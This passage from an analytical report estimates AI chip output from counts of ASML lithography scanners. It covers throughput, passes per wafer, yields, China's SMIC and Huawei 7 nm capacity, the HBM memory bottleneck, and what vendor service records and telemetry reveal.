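The estimate is much higher if the calculation uses ASML's rating for its current model, the NXE:3800E. Field upgrades in 2025 brought many of these scanners to their full 220 wafers per hour, and new ones ship at that speed, according to ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025). At 220 wafers per hour and 90% availability, a scanner makes 1.73 million passes a year, and a gigawatt requires 1.15 scanners. At that rate, 700 scanners could supply about 600 gigawatts a year, three times Patel's figure.

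Part of this threefold gap comes from dose. SemiAnalysis' *Intel's 14A Magic Bullet* explains that good images of finer features need exponentially higher doses, and higher doses slow the scanner. ASML rates an older model, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30 mJ/cm². The extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 5.5 seconds per wafer, raising the total from 21.2 to 26.7 seconds. If exposure time is proportional to dose, everything other than exposure takes about 10 seconds per wafer. A dose of 60 mJ/cm² would then take 43 seconds per wafer and reduce throughput to about 84 wafers per hour.

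Dose alone is unlikely to explain the gap on newer machines. Even if an NXE:3800E spent all its time exposing wafers, it would take a dose of 88 mJ/cm² to slow it from 220 wafers per hour to 75. The machine also spends time moving wafers, so the required dose would be higher. A few difficult layers may need that much, but an average that high would be surprising.

Older machines account for another part of the gap. About half of the EUV scanners in use date from before 2023. The best model at that time was rated at 160 wafers per hour, and earlier ones at 112 to 135 at the same dose. Stoppages and waiting also widen the gap, as they do for DUV scanners.

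ASML's own data show the combined effect. Maas and colleagues chart the cumulative number of wafers exposed on EUV scanners alongside the number of scanners shipped. Cumulative exposures rose from 59 million at the end of 2021 to 111 million at the end of 2022. Dividing each year's increase by the average number of scanners shipped and by the number of hours in the year gives the average hourly output per scanner, including hours when it was not running.

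| Year | Exposures (millions) | Average number of scanners shipped | Exposures per scanner per calendar hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 39 | 18 |
| 2020 | 16 | 66 | 28 |
| 2021 | 33 | 104 | 36 |
| 2022 | 52 | 151 | 39 |

The chart almost certainly counts each EUV pass as a separate exposure, so a wafer with 15 passes counts 15 times. The 52 million exposures in 2022 average 4.3 million a month. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) suggests that the world made only about 250,000 wafers a month with EUV at the time. This implies about 17 exposures per wafer, which is plausible once development and test wafers are included.

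Chen estimated from the same data that scanners averaged 904 exposures a day, or 38 per hour, in the last quarter of 2022. In his view, either they ran at 120 wafers per hour but were idle more than 60% of the time, or they ran much more slowly because of very high doses. Both probably lowered the average, which also includes scanners that customers were still installing. If a scanner takes six months after shipping to start work, the 2022 average rises from 39 to about 47 per hour.

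The best machines did much better. Maas and colleagues report that an NXE:3600D exposed more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week in June 2022, or 121 per hour, which is 76% of its rating. In the same year, 51 scanners each exposed more than half a million wafers, or at least 57 per hour. A well-run scanner can therefore come fairly close to its rating, but most of the fleet was far below that level.

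Output per scanner also varied between chipmakers. In 2021, TSMC had 50% of the world's EUV scanners but made 65% of the wafer passes, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Shares Major EUV Chipmaking Lead and Plans For 2nm Production Plant* (2021). On average, its scanners each made nearly twice as many passes as those elsewhere. An estimate of TSMC's EUV output based only on its share of scanners would have been too low.

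TSMC doubled the number of wafers per scanner per day between 2019 and 2023, partly by adjusting dose and photoresist, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* also credits shorter service times and less downtime. However, TSMC also reported ten times as many scanners and thirty times as many wafers, which implies that output per scanner tripled rather than doubled. The comparisons probably use different starting points.

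Patel's assumptions amount to 67.5 passes per calendar hour, well above the 39 measured in 2022. Newer machines narrow the gap. The fleet's average rating was about 140 wafers per hour in 2022 and should reach about 175 by the end of 2026, if about 140 of the 350 scanners run at 220. If scanners achieve the same fraction of their rating as in 2022, they now average about 49 passes per hour, and a gigawatt requires 4.7 scanners.

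They probably achieve more, because demand for chips is stronger and TSMC, which makes most AI processors, gets more from its machines. According to Live in the Future, ASML's rule of thumb in 2018 was that one EUV scanner could handle a single layer for 45,000 wafer starts per month. That is 62 passes per calendar hour, close to Patel's figure, though it describes a scanner in a well-run fab, not the fleet average. A range of 3.5 to 5 scanners per gigawatt seems reasonable, with Patel's estimate at the optimistic end. The rating of 220 is not a realistic basis for estimating actual output.

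### How sensitive the estimate is

The next table shows the number of scanners per gigawatt for different numbers of EUV passes on each 3 nm wafer and different levels of scanner utilisation. It keeps Patel's 75 wafers per hour and 90% availability, and leaves the passes for memory and 5 nm wafers unchanged.

| EUV passes per 3 nm wafer | 100% utilisation | 80% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
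| 19 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 25 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

Utilisation affects the number of scanners needed more than the number of passes per 3 nm wafer does. Raising the passes from 20 to 25 increases the number of scanners by 14%, because 3 nm wafers account for only about half the total. Lowering utilisation from 100% to 60% increases it by two-thirds. Across the table's range, 700 scanners correspond to about 110 to 210 gigawatts a year.

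The number of passes on memory wafers matters as much. Each additional pass on 170,000 DRAM wafers requires another 0.3 scanners per gigawatt. If DRAM needed seven passes instead of five, the number of scanners required would rise more than if 3 nm wafers needed 25 passes instead of 20.

For a single fab making only 3 nm logic, the number of passes matters much more. On Patel's assumptions, a fully utilised scanner supports about 2,500 wafer starts per month with 20 passes per wafer and 2,000 with 25. An analyst who knows only that a fab has 40 scanners could put its capacity at 80,000 or 100,000 wafers a month, even before considering other uncertainties.

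### From wafers to chips

The number of chips on a wafer depends mainly on the size of each chip, or die. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts incomplete dies around the edge. The maximum field of ASML's standard EUV scanners, 858 mm², caps the size of a single die unless the maker joins fields. A large AI processor comes close to that limit. A 300 mm wafer holds about 65 dies of 800 mm² each, or about 640 dies of 100 mm², roughly the size of a phone processor.

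Some dies have defects. In the simplest model, the yield, or share of dies that work, is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the 800 mm² dies work (29 per wafer), compared with 90% of the 100 mm² dies (about 580 per wafer). The same number of wafers and scanner passes can therefore produce twenty times as many working phone processors as large AI dies.

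The yield of large dies depends heavily on the defect rate. In a simple model, a wafer gives 43 good dies of 800 mm² at 0.05 defects per square centimetre, but only 13 at 0.2. Chipmakers keep their defect rates secret. They can also sell imperfect dies by switching off faulty sections, so the number of usable chips may be well above the model's estimate.

This provides a rough check on Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers. Suppose a Rubin package contains two 800 mm² processor dies and uses 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. A gigawatt then supplies 400,000 packages, or 800,000 dies. At 29 good dies per wafer, that takes about 28,000 wafers, about half of Patel's figure. Other chips could account for much of the rest, since Patel expects Nvidia's central processors and networking chips to move largely to 3 nm with the Rubin generation. His figure is plausible, but an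 analyst who assumed that all 55,000 wafers carried AI processors would overestimate how many Nvidia could sell.

### What an EUV count cannot separate

TSMC can use the same 3 nm scanners for phone chips one month and AI chips the next. According to Patel, Apple took the vast majority of TSMC's 3 nm production in 2025. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, cited SemiAnalysis figures that would give Nvidia more than 70% of it by 2027. The world's supply of AI chips could therefore rise steeply without anyone adding or moving a scanner. An observer needs information about TSMC's customers or masks to detect that change.

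Scanners used for logic and memory are just as hard to separate, and the balance between them can shift quickly. Memory makers were the smaller group of buyers in 2025, but by April 2026 they accounted for most of ASML's revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. SK Hynix alone ordered about 30 EUV scanners over two years, according to Tom's Hardware. Assigning a scanner to the wrong kind of fab causes a large error in the wafer estimate. On Patel's assumptions, one scanner can process about 118,000 DRAM wafers a year at five passes each, but only about 30,000 logic wafers at 20 passes each.

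A scanner's location usually shows whether it is used for logic or DRAM, because most fabs make only one of the two. It does not show how much of the DRAM goes to AI, because some wafers become high-bandwidth memory for AI processors and others become ordinary memory for phones and computers.

A count of scanners also doesn't show how heavily fabs use them. Maas and colleagues' chart shows about 13 million exposures in the first quarter of 2023, when the chip industry was in a downturn. That is 32 per scanner per hour, almost a fifth below the 2022 average, even though ASML had shipped nine more machines. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* lists heavier use of lithography machines by certain customers among the reasons ASML's service revenue grew in 2025. The company's machine data could presumably show which customers these were.

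Without such data, shortages are the best public clue to utilisation. In July 2026, the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that TSMC would get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV scanners in 2027 but wanted about 45, according to *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026). TSMC was also converting some of its 28 nm capacity to 3 nm. A company this short of capacity is unlikely to leave many scanners idle, so it is reasonable to assume that TSMC's utilisation was high in 2026. The same assumption would be risky for a chipmaker with few customers.

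### Comparing the result with actual AI capacity

At Patel's ratio of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, the 314 EUV scanners in use in spring 2026 could supply about 90 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, which would take 70 scanners, or 22% of the fleet.

The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because the 20 gigawatts cover only data centres in the United States and include many chips made before 2026. Many of the chips are also from Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, which needs fewer EUV passes because it uses a process from TSMC's 5 nm family. Even if the worldwide figure were 30 gigawatts, the scanner count would still overstate AI chip production threefold.

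SemiAnalysis tracks data centres through land purchases, permits and turbine orders, so its 20-gigawatt estimate does not depend on scanner counts. But the same firm produced both estimates, which makes each a weak check on the other.

Spending by data-centre companies offers a more independent check, though it still relies on Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. In March 2026, forecasts put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $600 billion for the year, which would buy 12 gigawatts at that cost. The roughly $1 trillion that Patel estimates for the whole supply chain would buy 20. Some of this money pays for sites and turbines that will not be ready for years, and some of the capacity opening in 2026 was paid for earlier. Still, the budgets are consistent with AI capacity growing by tens of gigawatts a year, and are too small for anything close to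 90.

A count of EUV scanners is therefore more useful as a ceiling on AI chip production than as an estimate of it. The United States has an estimated 30 scanners, which puts its ceiling at about 9 gigawatts a year using Patel's ratio, or 26 gigawatts if every scanner ran at 220 wafers per hour. Both figures assume that US fabs make the memory as well as the processors. The formula gives zero for China, although SMIC has made 7 nm chips without EUV scanners.

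## Estimating China's advanced output from its immersion scanners

SMIC makes its 7 nm chips on immersion scanners, so an estimate of China's advanced output has to start from those machines. The formula needs one more term than the EUV formula, for the share of scanner capacity used for advanced chips, because the same immersion scanner can print 28 nm wafers one week and 7 nm wafers the next.

### The allocation problem

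The extra term is allocation, the share of immersion passes that go to advanced wafers:

advanced wafers per year = immersion passes per year × allocation ÷ immersion passes per advanced wafer

The passes per year come from the same calculation as for EUV.

The estimates below count only logic at 7 nm or below as advanced, which is narrower than the 16/14 nm limit in the export rules.

The allocation to advanced chips has to be measured as a share of passes because an advanced wafer takes far more scanner time than a mature one. Suppose a company makes 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm with 50 immersion passes each, and 100,000 at 28 nm with 10 passes each. The 7 nm wafers are a sixth of its output but take half of its passes. An analyst who used the share of wafers would allocate only a sixth of the passes to 7 nm and underestimate advanced output by a factor of three.

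Chinese chipmakers don't publish how they allocate their scanners, and what they tell their suppliers may be unreliable. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that their NXT:1980i scanners were "purportedly" for fabs making mature chips. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, accused SMIC of buying equipment for 28 nm production and using it at 7 nm. They didn't say how many machines were involved, so the accusation doesn't help in estimating the number.

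Most of the ASML machines in China probably make other chips. Liang's *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China* reached that conclusion in December 2023 about a fleet that included every type of machine. Memory makers also need immersion scanners. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, relies on immersion multi-patterning for its newer generations. It should reach about 350,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. If each wafer takes 15 immersion passes, which is only a guess, CXMT alone would occupy nearly 60 scanners.

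Mature logic also competes for scanner time. SMIC ran at 93.7% of its capacity in mid-2026 and Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, at 102.8%, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). With lines this full, a company that moves a scanner from 28 nm to 7 nm gives up chips it could have sold. SMIC might still do it because the government wants more AI chips, but the lost sales give it a reason to limit how many scanners it moves.

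### Why a 7 nm wafer needs so many passes

An immersion scanner has a resolution of 38 nm, which gives a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of 76 nm. Doubling the lines reduces the pitch to 38 nm, and doubling them again reduces it to 19 nm.

SMIC calls its successive 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. Doubling the lines once is enough for N+2. The tightest metal lines in N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, according to a SemiAnalysis teardown described in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. SMIC has to double these lines twice to reach that pitch.

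The second doubling needs no further scanner pass. Most of the added passes come from cutting the lines where wires should end. Cuts very close together cannot share a mask, so a crowded layer needs several cut masks, each with its own pass.

A forum post on SemiWiki estimates the passes for SMIC's four lowest metal layers from images of opened chips:

| Metal layer | N+2 passes | N+3 passes |
|---|---|---|
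| M0 | 4 | 4–5 |
| M1 | 4 | 4 |
| M2 | 3 | 3 |
| M3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 14–15 |

On these layers, N+3 takes at most one more pass than N+2. The vertical connections between layers can need similar numbers of masks in both processes, though the post allows for one more pass there too. It is therefore hard to tell from a fab's scanner count which process it is running.

These numbers are the author's inferences, but TSMC's experience supports them. At a 2019 conference, TSMC described a DUV-only version of a dense 5 nm metal layer that took five masks. Pass counts can also rise for reasons other than density. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* (Chen) describes a SMIC patent application that combines quadruple patterning with further exposures, apparently to give chip designers more freedom at looser pitches.

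Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process uses more than 60 lithography layers per wafer, about 40 of them critical. The rest can run on older or dry scanners. A reasonable range is therefore 40 to 60 immersion passes per wafer, though both figures come from the same firm. N+3 probably needs a few more passes.

EUV removes many of these passes. In a comparison cited by Tom's Hardware, a DUV-only 7 nm process needs about 19 spacer-defined masks up to the second metal layer, while TSMC's N7+, a 7 nm process with some EUV layers, needs about 10. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* points out that TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm chips on DUV alone before SMIC did. According to Patel, Ahmad and Xie, TSMC reached more than 100,000 wafers a month this way on the original NXT:1980i.

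### What one year's purchases could support

The committee's percentages imply that China bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, mostly from the NXT:1980i family. The next table shows how many advanced wafers these scanners could support if they printed nothing else.

| Input | Upper bound | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 90 | 90 |
| Wafers per hour | 275 | 165 |
| Availability | 97% | 95% |
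| Utilisation | 100% | 80% |
| Allocation | 100% | 100% |
| Immersion passes per wafer | 40 | 60 |
| Advanced wafer starts per month | 438,000 | 137,000 |

The upper bound uses ASML's rated speed and claimed uptime for the NXT:1980Di and assumes the scanner never waits for a wafer. The cautious case uses 165 wafers per hour, a figure from Patel, Ahmad and Xie, who halved the newest model's 330 to allow for high doses and older machines. This is probably too slow, since doubling the dose does not double the time per wafer. After allowing for downtime and waiting, the cautious case gives about 3,000 passes a day, or 65% of the highest daily output ASML lists for the similar NXT:2000i.

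Even in the cautious case, one year's purchases could support three times the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis attributes to SMIC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and describes these figures as conservative.

The range of possible output is even wider for the whole fleet. China bought roughly 230 to 260 immersion scanners from 2022 to 2025. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts imports from 2021 to 2024 at about 180, which is consistent with the 167 that the committee's percentages imply for 2022 to 2024. If 245 scanners run at the cautious speed and each wafer needs 50 passes, allocating 5% of their capacity to advanced chips gives about 22,000 advanced wafers a month, 10% gives 45,000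 and 25% gives 112,000. The sales data don't rule out any of these figures.

The national scanner count is therefore a very loose limit on China's current advanced output. A count for a single fab is much more useful. Patel, Ahmad and Xie reported in 2023 that SMIC's first 7 nm fab would have 15 immersion scanners, and calculated that it could make 30,000 wafers a month with 60 passes each, allowing no time for repairs or waiting. With 95% availability and 80% utilisation, the 15 scanners could process 23,000 wafers a month, or 34,000 if each wafer takes only 40 passes. That range is narrow enough to test a company's claims, but calculating it requires knowing which scanners are in the fab and that they are used for nothing else.

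### Newer estimates of China's capacity

Estimates published in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. Nikkei's sources put China's 7 nm and 5 nm output at fewer than 20,000 wafers in February, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). China aims to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some of the sources mentioned a goal of another 500,000 by 2030. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese commentary from July, gives an unsourced target of 70,000 wafers a month for SMIC's N+2 line at the end of 2026.

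The table converts these numbers into scanners, again at the cautious speed and with 40 to 60 passes per wafer.

| Estimate or target | Wafers per month | Immersion scanners needed |
|---|---|---|
| China, early 2026 (Nikkei, via TrendForce) | under 20,000 | at most 9–13 |
| SMIC, end of 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | 45,000 | 20–30 |
| SMIC, 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | 60,000 | 26–39 |
| SMIC's N+2 target, end of 2026 (TMTPost) | 70,000 | 31–46 |
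| SMIC, 2027 (SemiAnalysis) | 80,000 | 35–52 |
| China's target for 2027–28 (Nikkei, via TrendForce) | 100,000 | 44–66 |
| Further capacity sought by 2030 (Nikkei, via TrendForce) | 500,000 | 220–330 |

Chinese fabs already own enough scanners for every row except the last, the 2030 ambition. That would require about as many immersion scanners as China bought in the past four years, all used for advanced logic, so the number of scanners would become a serious constraint.

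The AI Futures Project argues that China can expand 7 nm production only by importing machines until it has good domestic ones. This is too strong for the next year or two, because SMIC could convert scanners that now print mature chips, but it is much more convincing for 2030.

*CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028* (Kim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects SMIC to add 30,000 to 50,000 advanced wafers a month every year until 2031. The bank forecasts that China's supply will grow by 46% a year to 410,000 wafers a month in 2035, which implies a supply of about 9,300 a month in 2025. It is unclear whether this counts every wafer or only the share that yields working chips. If it counts only the working share and the yield was about 20%, China started roughly 47,000 wafers a month, almost the same as SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC. If it counts every wafer, the figure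 is about a fifth of SemiAnalysis's estimate.

UBS's lower estimate is harder to accept. The bank estimated that China could start 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 22/28 nm and below, according to *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* in Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware infers that 7 nm capacity is considerably smaller. UBS's total looks low for a country that has spent years building 28 nm fabs. SMIC alone added about 50,000 wafers a month of 300 mm capacity in 2025, TrendForce reports, though that figure covers all nodes.

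A fair estimate of China's advanced output in early 2026 is 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month. The low end comes from Nikkei's anonymous sources and the high end from SemiAnalysis's model. SMIC uses its fabs heavily, so idle lines are unlikely to explain the gap.

### Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked fabs

Estimates that cover only SMIC can also miss other companies' production. Reuters reported in 2026 that Hua Hong could make 7 nm chips and that Huawei was involved. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of the year, and the Chinese processor designer Biren plans to use the line. Hua Hong may have adopted SMIC's process and probably uses older ASML scanners.

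Five thousand wafers a month would occupy only two to four immersion scanners. Hua Hong was already expanding its 28 nm and 22 nm production, which uses the same kind of machine, so it may not have needed to buy any scanners specifically for 7 nm. In that case, a national inventory of scanners would look the same before and after 7 nm production began. A list of scanners by company would not reveal the change either, unless the analyst had a reason to raise Hua Hong's allocation to advanced production above zero.

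Several companies linked to Huawei may follow. TrendForce reports that PXW runs pilot lines for Huawei and that Dongguan Guangmao Technologies aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. In 2025 SemiAnalysis cited reports that Huawei's own fabs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. Nikkei's low figure for the whole country makes that doubtful for advanced chips, but the fabs do have equipment. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024.

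### Yield and the other machines

SMIC also loses more of its chips to defects than TSMC does. In 2023 Patel, Ahmad and Xie heard that SMIC's 7 nm process had a defect density of about 0.14, roughly twice that of comparable TSMC processes. If the unit is defects per square centimetre, the simple yield model predicts a yield of 87% for a 100 mm² phone processor but only 33% for an 800 mm² AI die. That leaves about 21 good AI dies per wafer, compared with 37 at half the defect density.

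Goldman Sachs is more pessimistic about SMIC, forecasting a yield of 23% in 2026, 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035. TMTPost puts the yield for 2025 at just over 50%. These figures may refer to chips of different sizes. At a 23% yield, a wafer of 800 mm² dies produces 15 good ones.

N+3 seems to do worse. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that SMIC can make a production-quality phone processor on N+3, but that low yields make the process unsuitable for large data-centre chips. Designers can reduce the problem by joining several smaller dies in one package, an approach TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) discusses for Huawei.

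Better scanners would not necessarily fix N+3's poor yield. According to the SemiWiki post, SMIC already has at least nine of the more precise NXT:2000i and 2050i scanners. At the cautious speed, they can make about 820,000 passes a month, enough for the ten most demanding passes on 82,000 wafers. The post attributes the poor yield partly to the added deposition and etching, where small errors in film thickness make the lines uneven.

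A fab with enough scanners may therefore lack other equipment. But most deposition, etching and measuring machines for 7 nm also suit 28 nm, according to Patel, Ahmad and Xie, so Chinese buyers have been able to obtain many of them. Between 2021 and 2024, one equipment maker applied for 196 US licences to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates. The committee found that the US government approved 110 and denied 22. It thought the approved machines were very likely not advanced ones, but if the same machines work at both nodes, SMIC could still use them to make 7 nm chips.

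Domestic suppliers fill part of the gap. They won more than 40% of Chinese fabs' purchases of etching and thin-film deposition tools in 2025 but only 25% of purchases of measurement tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. They are much weaker in materials. Chinese companies hold less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners need, so a photoresist shortage could leave a fab's scanners idle.

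Cost is a less strict limit. Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV raises lithography costs by 55–60%. Since lithography is about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, the total processing cost rises by 17–18%, which they round to 20%. Lower yields raise the cost per chip further, but a government that subsidises production for strategic reasons may accept that.

### Memory as the tighter limit on AI chips

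An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside it in the same package. SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that HBM had replaced SMIC's capacity as the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

China had obtained about 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. The 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, at about eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

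With unlimited memory, they expected SMIC's capacity to support more than 5 million units. That agrees with the wafer arithmetic. At 60,000 wafers a month, 65 dies of 800 mm² per wafer and a 23% yield, SMIC would make about 10.8 million good dies a year, enough for 5.4 million units with two dies each. This assumes that SMIC makes no phone processors. Even if memory supply were ten times the forecast, it would still limit output more than SMIC's capacity.

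CXMT has plenty of scanners and wafers for HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that less than half of its wafer capacity would be enough for tens of millions of stacks. In 2025, CXMT lacked the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, including machines for making the vertical connections through each chip, and experience in stacking the chips with a good yield. A scanner count is therefore almost no help in predicting how soon these limits will ease.

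Evidence from 2026 suggests that memory is still scarce. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that in September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its new Ascend 950DT card, 20–50% above its prices two months earlier, and attributes the increase to the cost of HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese memory maker was producing HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was nevertheless shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, so SemiAnalysis's forecast, which relied on CXMT, may be too low. Goldman Sachs expects CXMT to meet 40% of China's HBM demand by 2028.

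SMIC's capacity may be a limit at the same time as memory. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call it a more immediate constraint than chip design. Huawei may have first claim on SMIC's wafers but run short of memory, while smaller designers cannot get wafers.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Estimates for 2025 agree closely, but those for 2026 do not.

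| Year | Huawei AI chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | SemiAnalysis, shipments |
| 2025 | 805,000 | SemiAnalysis, forecast from September |
| 2025 | 812,000 | TMTPost, cards shipped |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | SemiAnalysis, with memory from CXMT alone |
| 2026 | about 1.1 million | 43% of TMTPost's total for SMIC |
| 2026 | more than 5 million | SemiAnalysis, if memory were unlimited |

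The low estimate for 2026 leaves out any foreign memory that Huawei still had. SemiAnalysis's figures for Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 add up to 1.3 million units, many of them single-die 910Bs, while the foreign memory stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Unless other Chinese companies used the remaining stacks, Huawei could have carried over enough for another 300,000 910Cs, which would double the forecast.

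TMTPost says that SMIC's N+2 line can supply 2.6 million AI chips a year and that Huawei has 43% of the capacity. At 70,000 wafers a month, that is about three AI chips per wafer, but even a 23% yield would give seven chips of two dies each. The number may be low because wafer output was well below the year-end target for most of 2026, or because many of the wafers carry phone processors. TMTPost also equates Huawei's 43% with 15,000 wafers a month, although 43% of 70,000 is 30,000. Its estimate of 1.1 million AI chips a year for Huawei is at best a rough guide.

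Production figures are also easy to confuse because a unit can contain more than one die. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 units for 2025 include 653,000 of the two-die 910C, so they contain about 1.46 million dies. Two analysts who agree on Huawei's production could therefore publish numbers that differ by about 80% if one counts units and the other counts dies.

Shipments are also a poor measure of what Chinese scanners produced. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to SemiAnalysis. The chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained roughly 2 million dies, so TSMC could have supplied all of them. SMIC did make Ascend dies in those years, but estimating its capacity from Huawei's shipments would have counted dies made in Taiwan as SMIC's output.

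## What servicing, spare parts and machine data tell the vendor

ASML has to guess less than outsiders do about how hard a fab runs its scanners and how many of them it uses for advanced chips. Its engineers install, repair and upgrade the machines, and each job leaves a dated record of one scanner at one site. From these records, ASML can tell fairly well where a scanner is and how much work it does. ASML has much more difficulty telling which chips the scanner prints, because chipmakers guard that information.

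### What each service record contains

ASML doesn't publish its service records. The table infers their contents from how ASML and its light-source subsidiary, Cymer, describe their service work.

| Record | Location | Configuration | Activity | Delay | Can the fab withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and acceptance test | Exact site | Complete | None yet | None | No |
| Engineer's visit | Exact site | Whatever the engineer works on | Counter readings on the day | Days | Yes, if its own staff can do the work |
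| Remote fault diagnosis | Probable site | Settings of the faulty part | The period before the fault | Minutes to days | Yes, but repairs take longer |
| Parts order | Delivery address | Type of laser or module | Wear since the last replacement | Months | Partly, by stockpiling or buying elsewhere |
| Software update | Identity of the machine | Version and options | Little | Weeks or months | Yes, by refusing the update |
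| Paid upgrade | Exact site | New speed or accuracy | A sign that the fab wants more output | Weeks | Only by going without the upgrade |

ASML gets its most complete data on a machine from acceptance tests, which measure how fast and accurately it works when the customer takes it over. ASML says it shipped the first EXE:5200B, a High NA scanner rated at 175 wafers per hour, in April 2025 and later demonstrated the full specification at a customer's site. The test results go out of date as parts wear and the fab changes its settings, but ASML gets newer data from later visits and upgrades.

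The upgrades a fab buys are also a clue to its plans. ASML sells options that improve throughput, patterning and overlay. A fab that buys better overlay for an old immersion scanner probably wants to print finer layers, though it may only want to improve the yield of its mature chips. A fab that buys higher throughput wants more wafers.

Parts orders can continue for decades. ASML introduced the PAS 5500 scanner in the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines are still in use. Some of their electronics are obsolete, so the company is redesigning critical components to keep the machines running until at least 2035. A fab that bought its machine second-hand may never have dealt with ASML before, but when one of these components fails, it will probably have to contact the company, directly or through a dealer.

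A parts order gives a delivery address, but the part may end up elsewhere, because a company with several fabs can have everything delivered to one warehouse. ASML can be much surer of a machine's location when its own engineers fit the part, because they see the machine.

### What a scanner logs and what leaves the fab

Telemetry is the data a machine records about its own condition and activity. Scanners produce a lot of it because they have to correct themselves constantly. ASML describes a loop in which its YieldStar instruments measure overlay on printed wafers and the scanner adjusts from one wafer to the next. ASML's software calculates corrections for each exposure, and a computing platform combines data from a fab's lithography and measuring machines.

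The fab has detailed data on what its scanners do, but ASML may not receive all of it. The table separates claims that public documents support from reasonable guesses.

| Quantity | Why someone needs it | Evidence that it reaches the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Light-source pulses | Billing and maintenance | Documented for Cymer's service contracts |
| Wafers exposed | Tracking productivity | ASML has published totals and some counts for individual machines |
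| Stoppages and lost connections | Repair | ASML says it detects these across the EUV fleet |
| Dose | Controlling each exposure | Inferred, since engineers need it to diagnose a weak light source |
| Overlay | Correcting the next wafer | Documented inside the fab; any transfer to ASML is inferred |
| Chip, layer and mask names | Scheduling production | No public evidence |

There is good evidence that the vendor gets wafer counts. ASML reported that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA scanners by the end of 2025, although most of those machines were in research facilities. Maas and colleagues' figure of 51 EUV scanners with more than half a million exposures each in 2022 also required a count for each scanner, either from the machine or from its owner.

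No comparable public claim covers immersion scanners in China. Some Chinese fabs may send ASML detailed logs and others none at all.

Chipmakers have the strongest reasons to hide the data in the last row of the table. Their dose settings, layer counts and yields are trade secrets, and a reader could learn from a list of masks which customers' chips a fab was making. Chipmakers presumably keep these data on their own networks, or remove the names before sending logs for diagnosis.

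ASML's staff may still know more than its central database contains. Chipmakers use ASML's software to choose imaging conditions and adjust mask patterns while they develop a new process. An ASML engineer who helps with that work can probably tell whether the process is 28 nm or 7 nm. The agreement with the customer determines what the engineer may pass on, even inside ASML.

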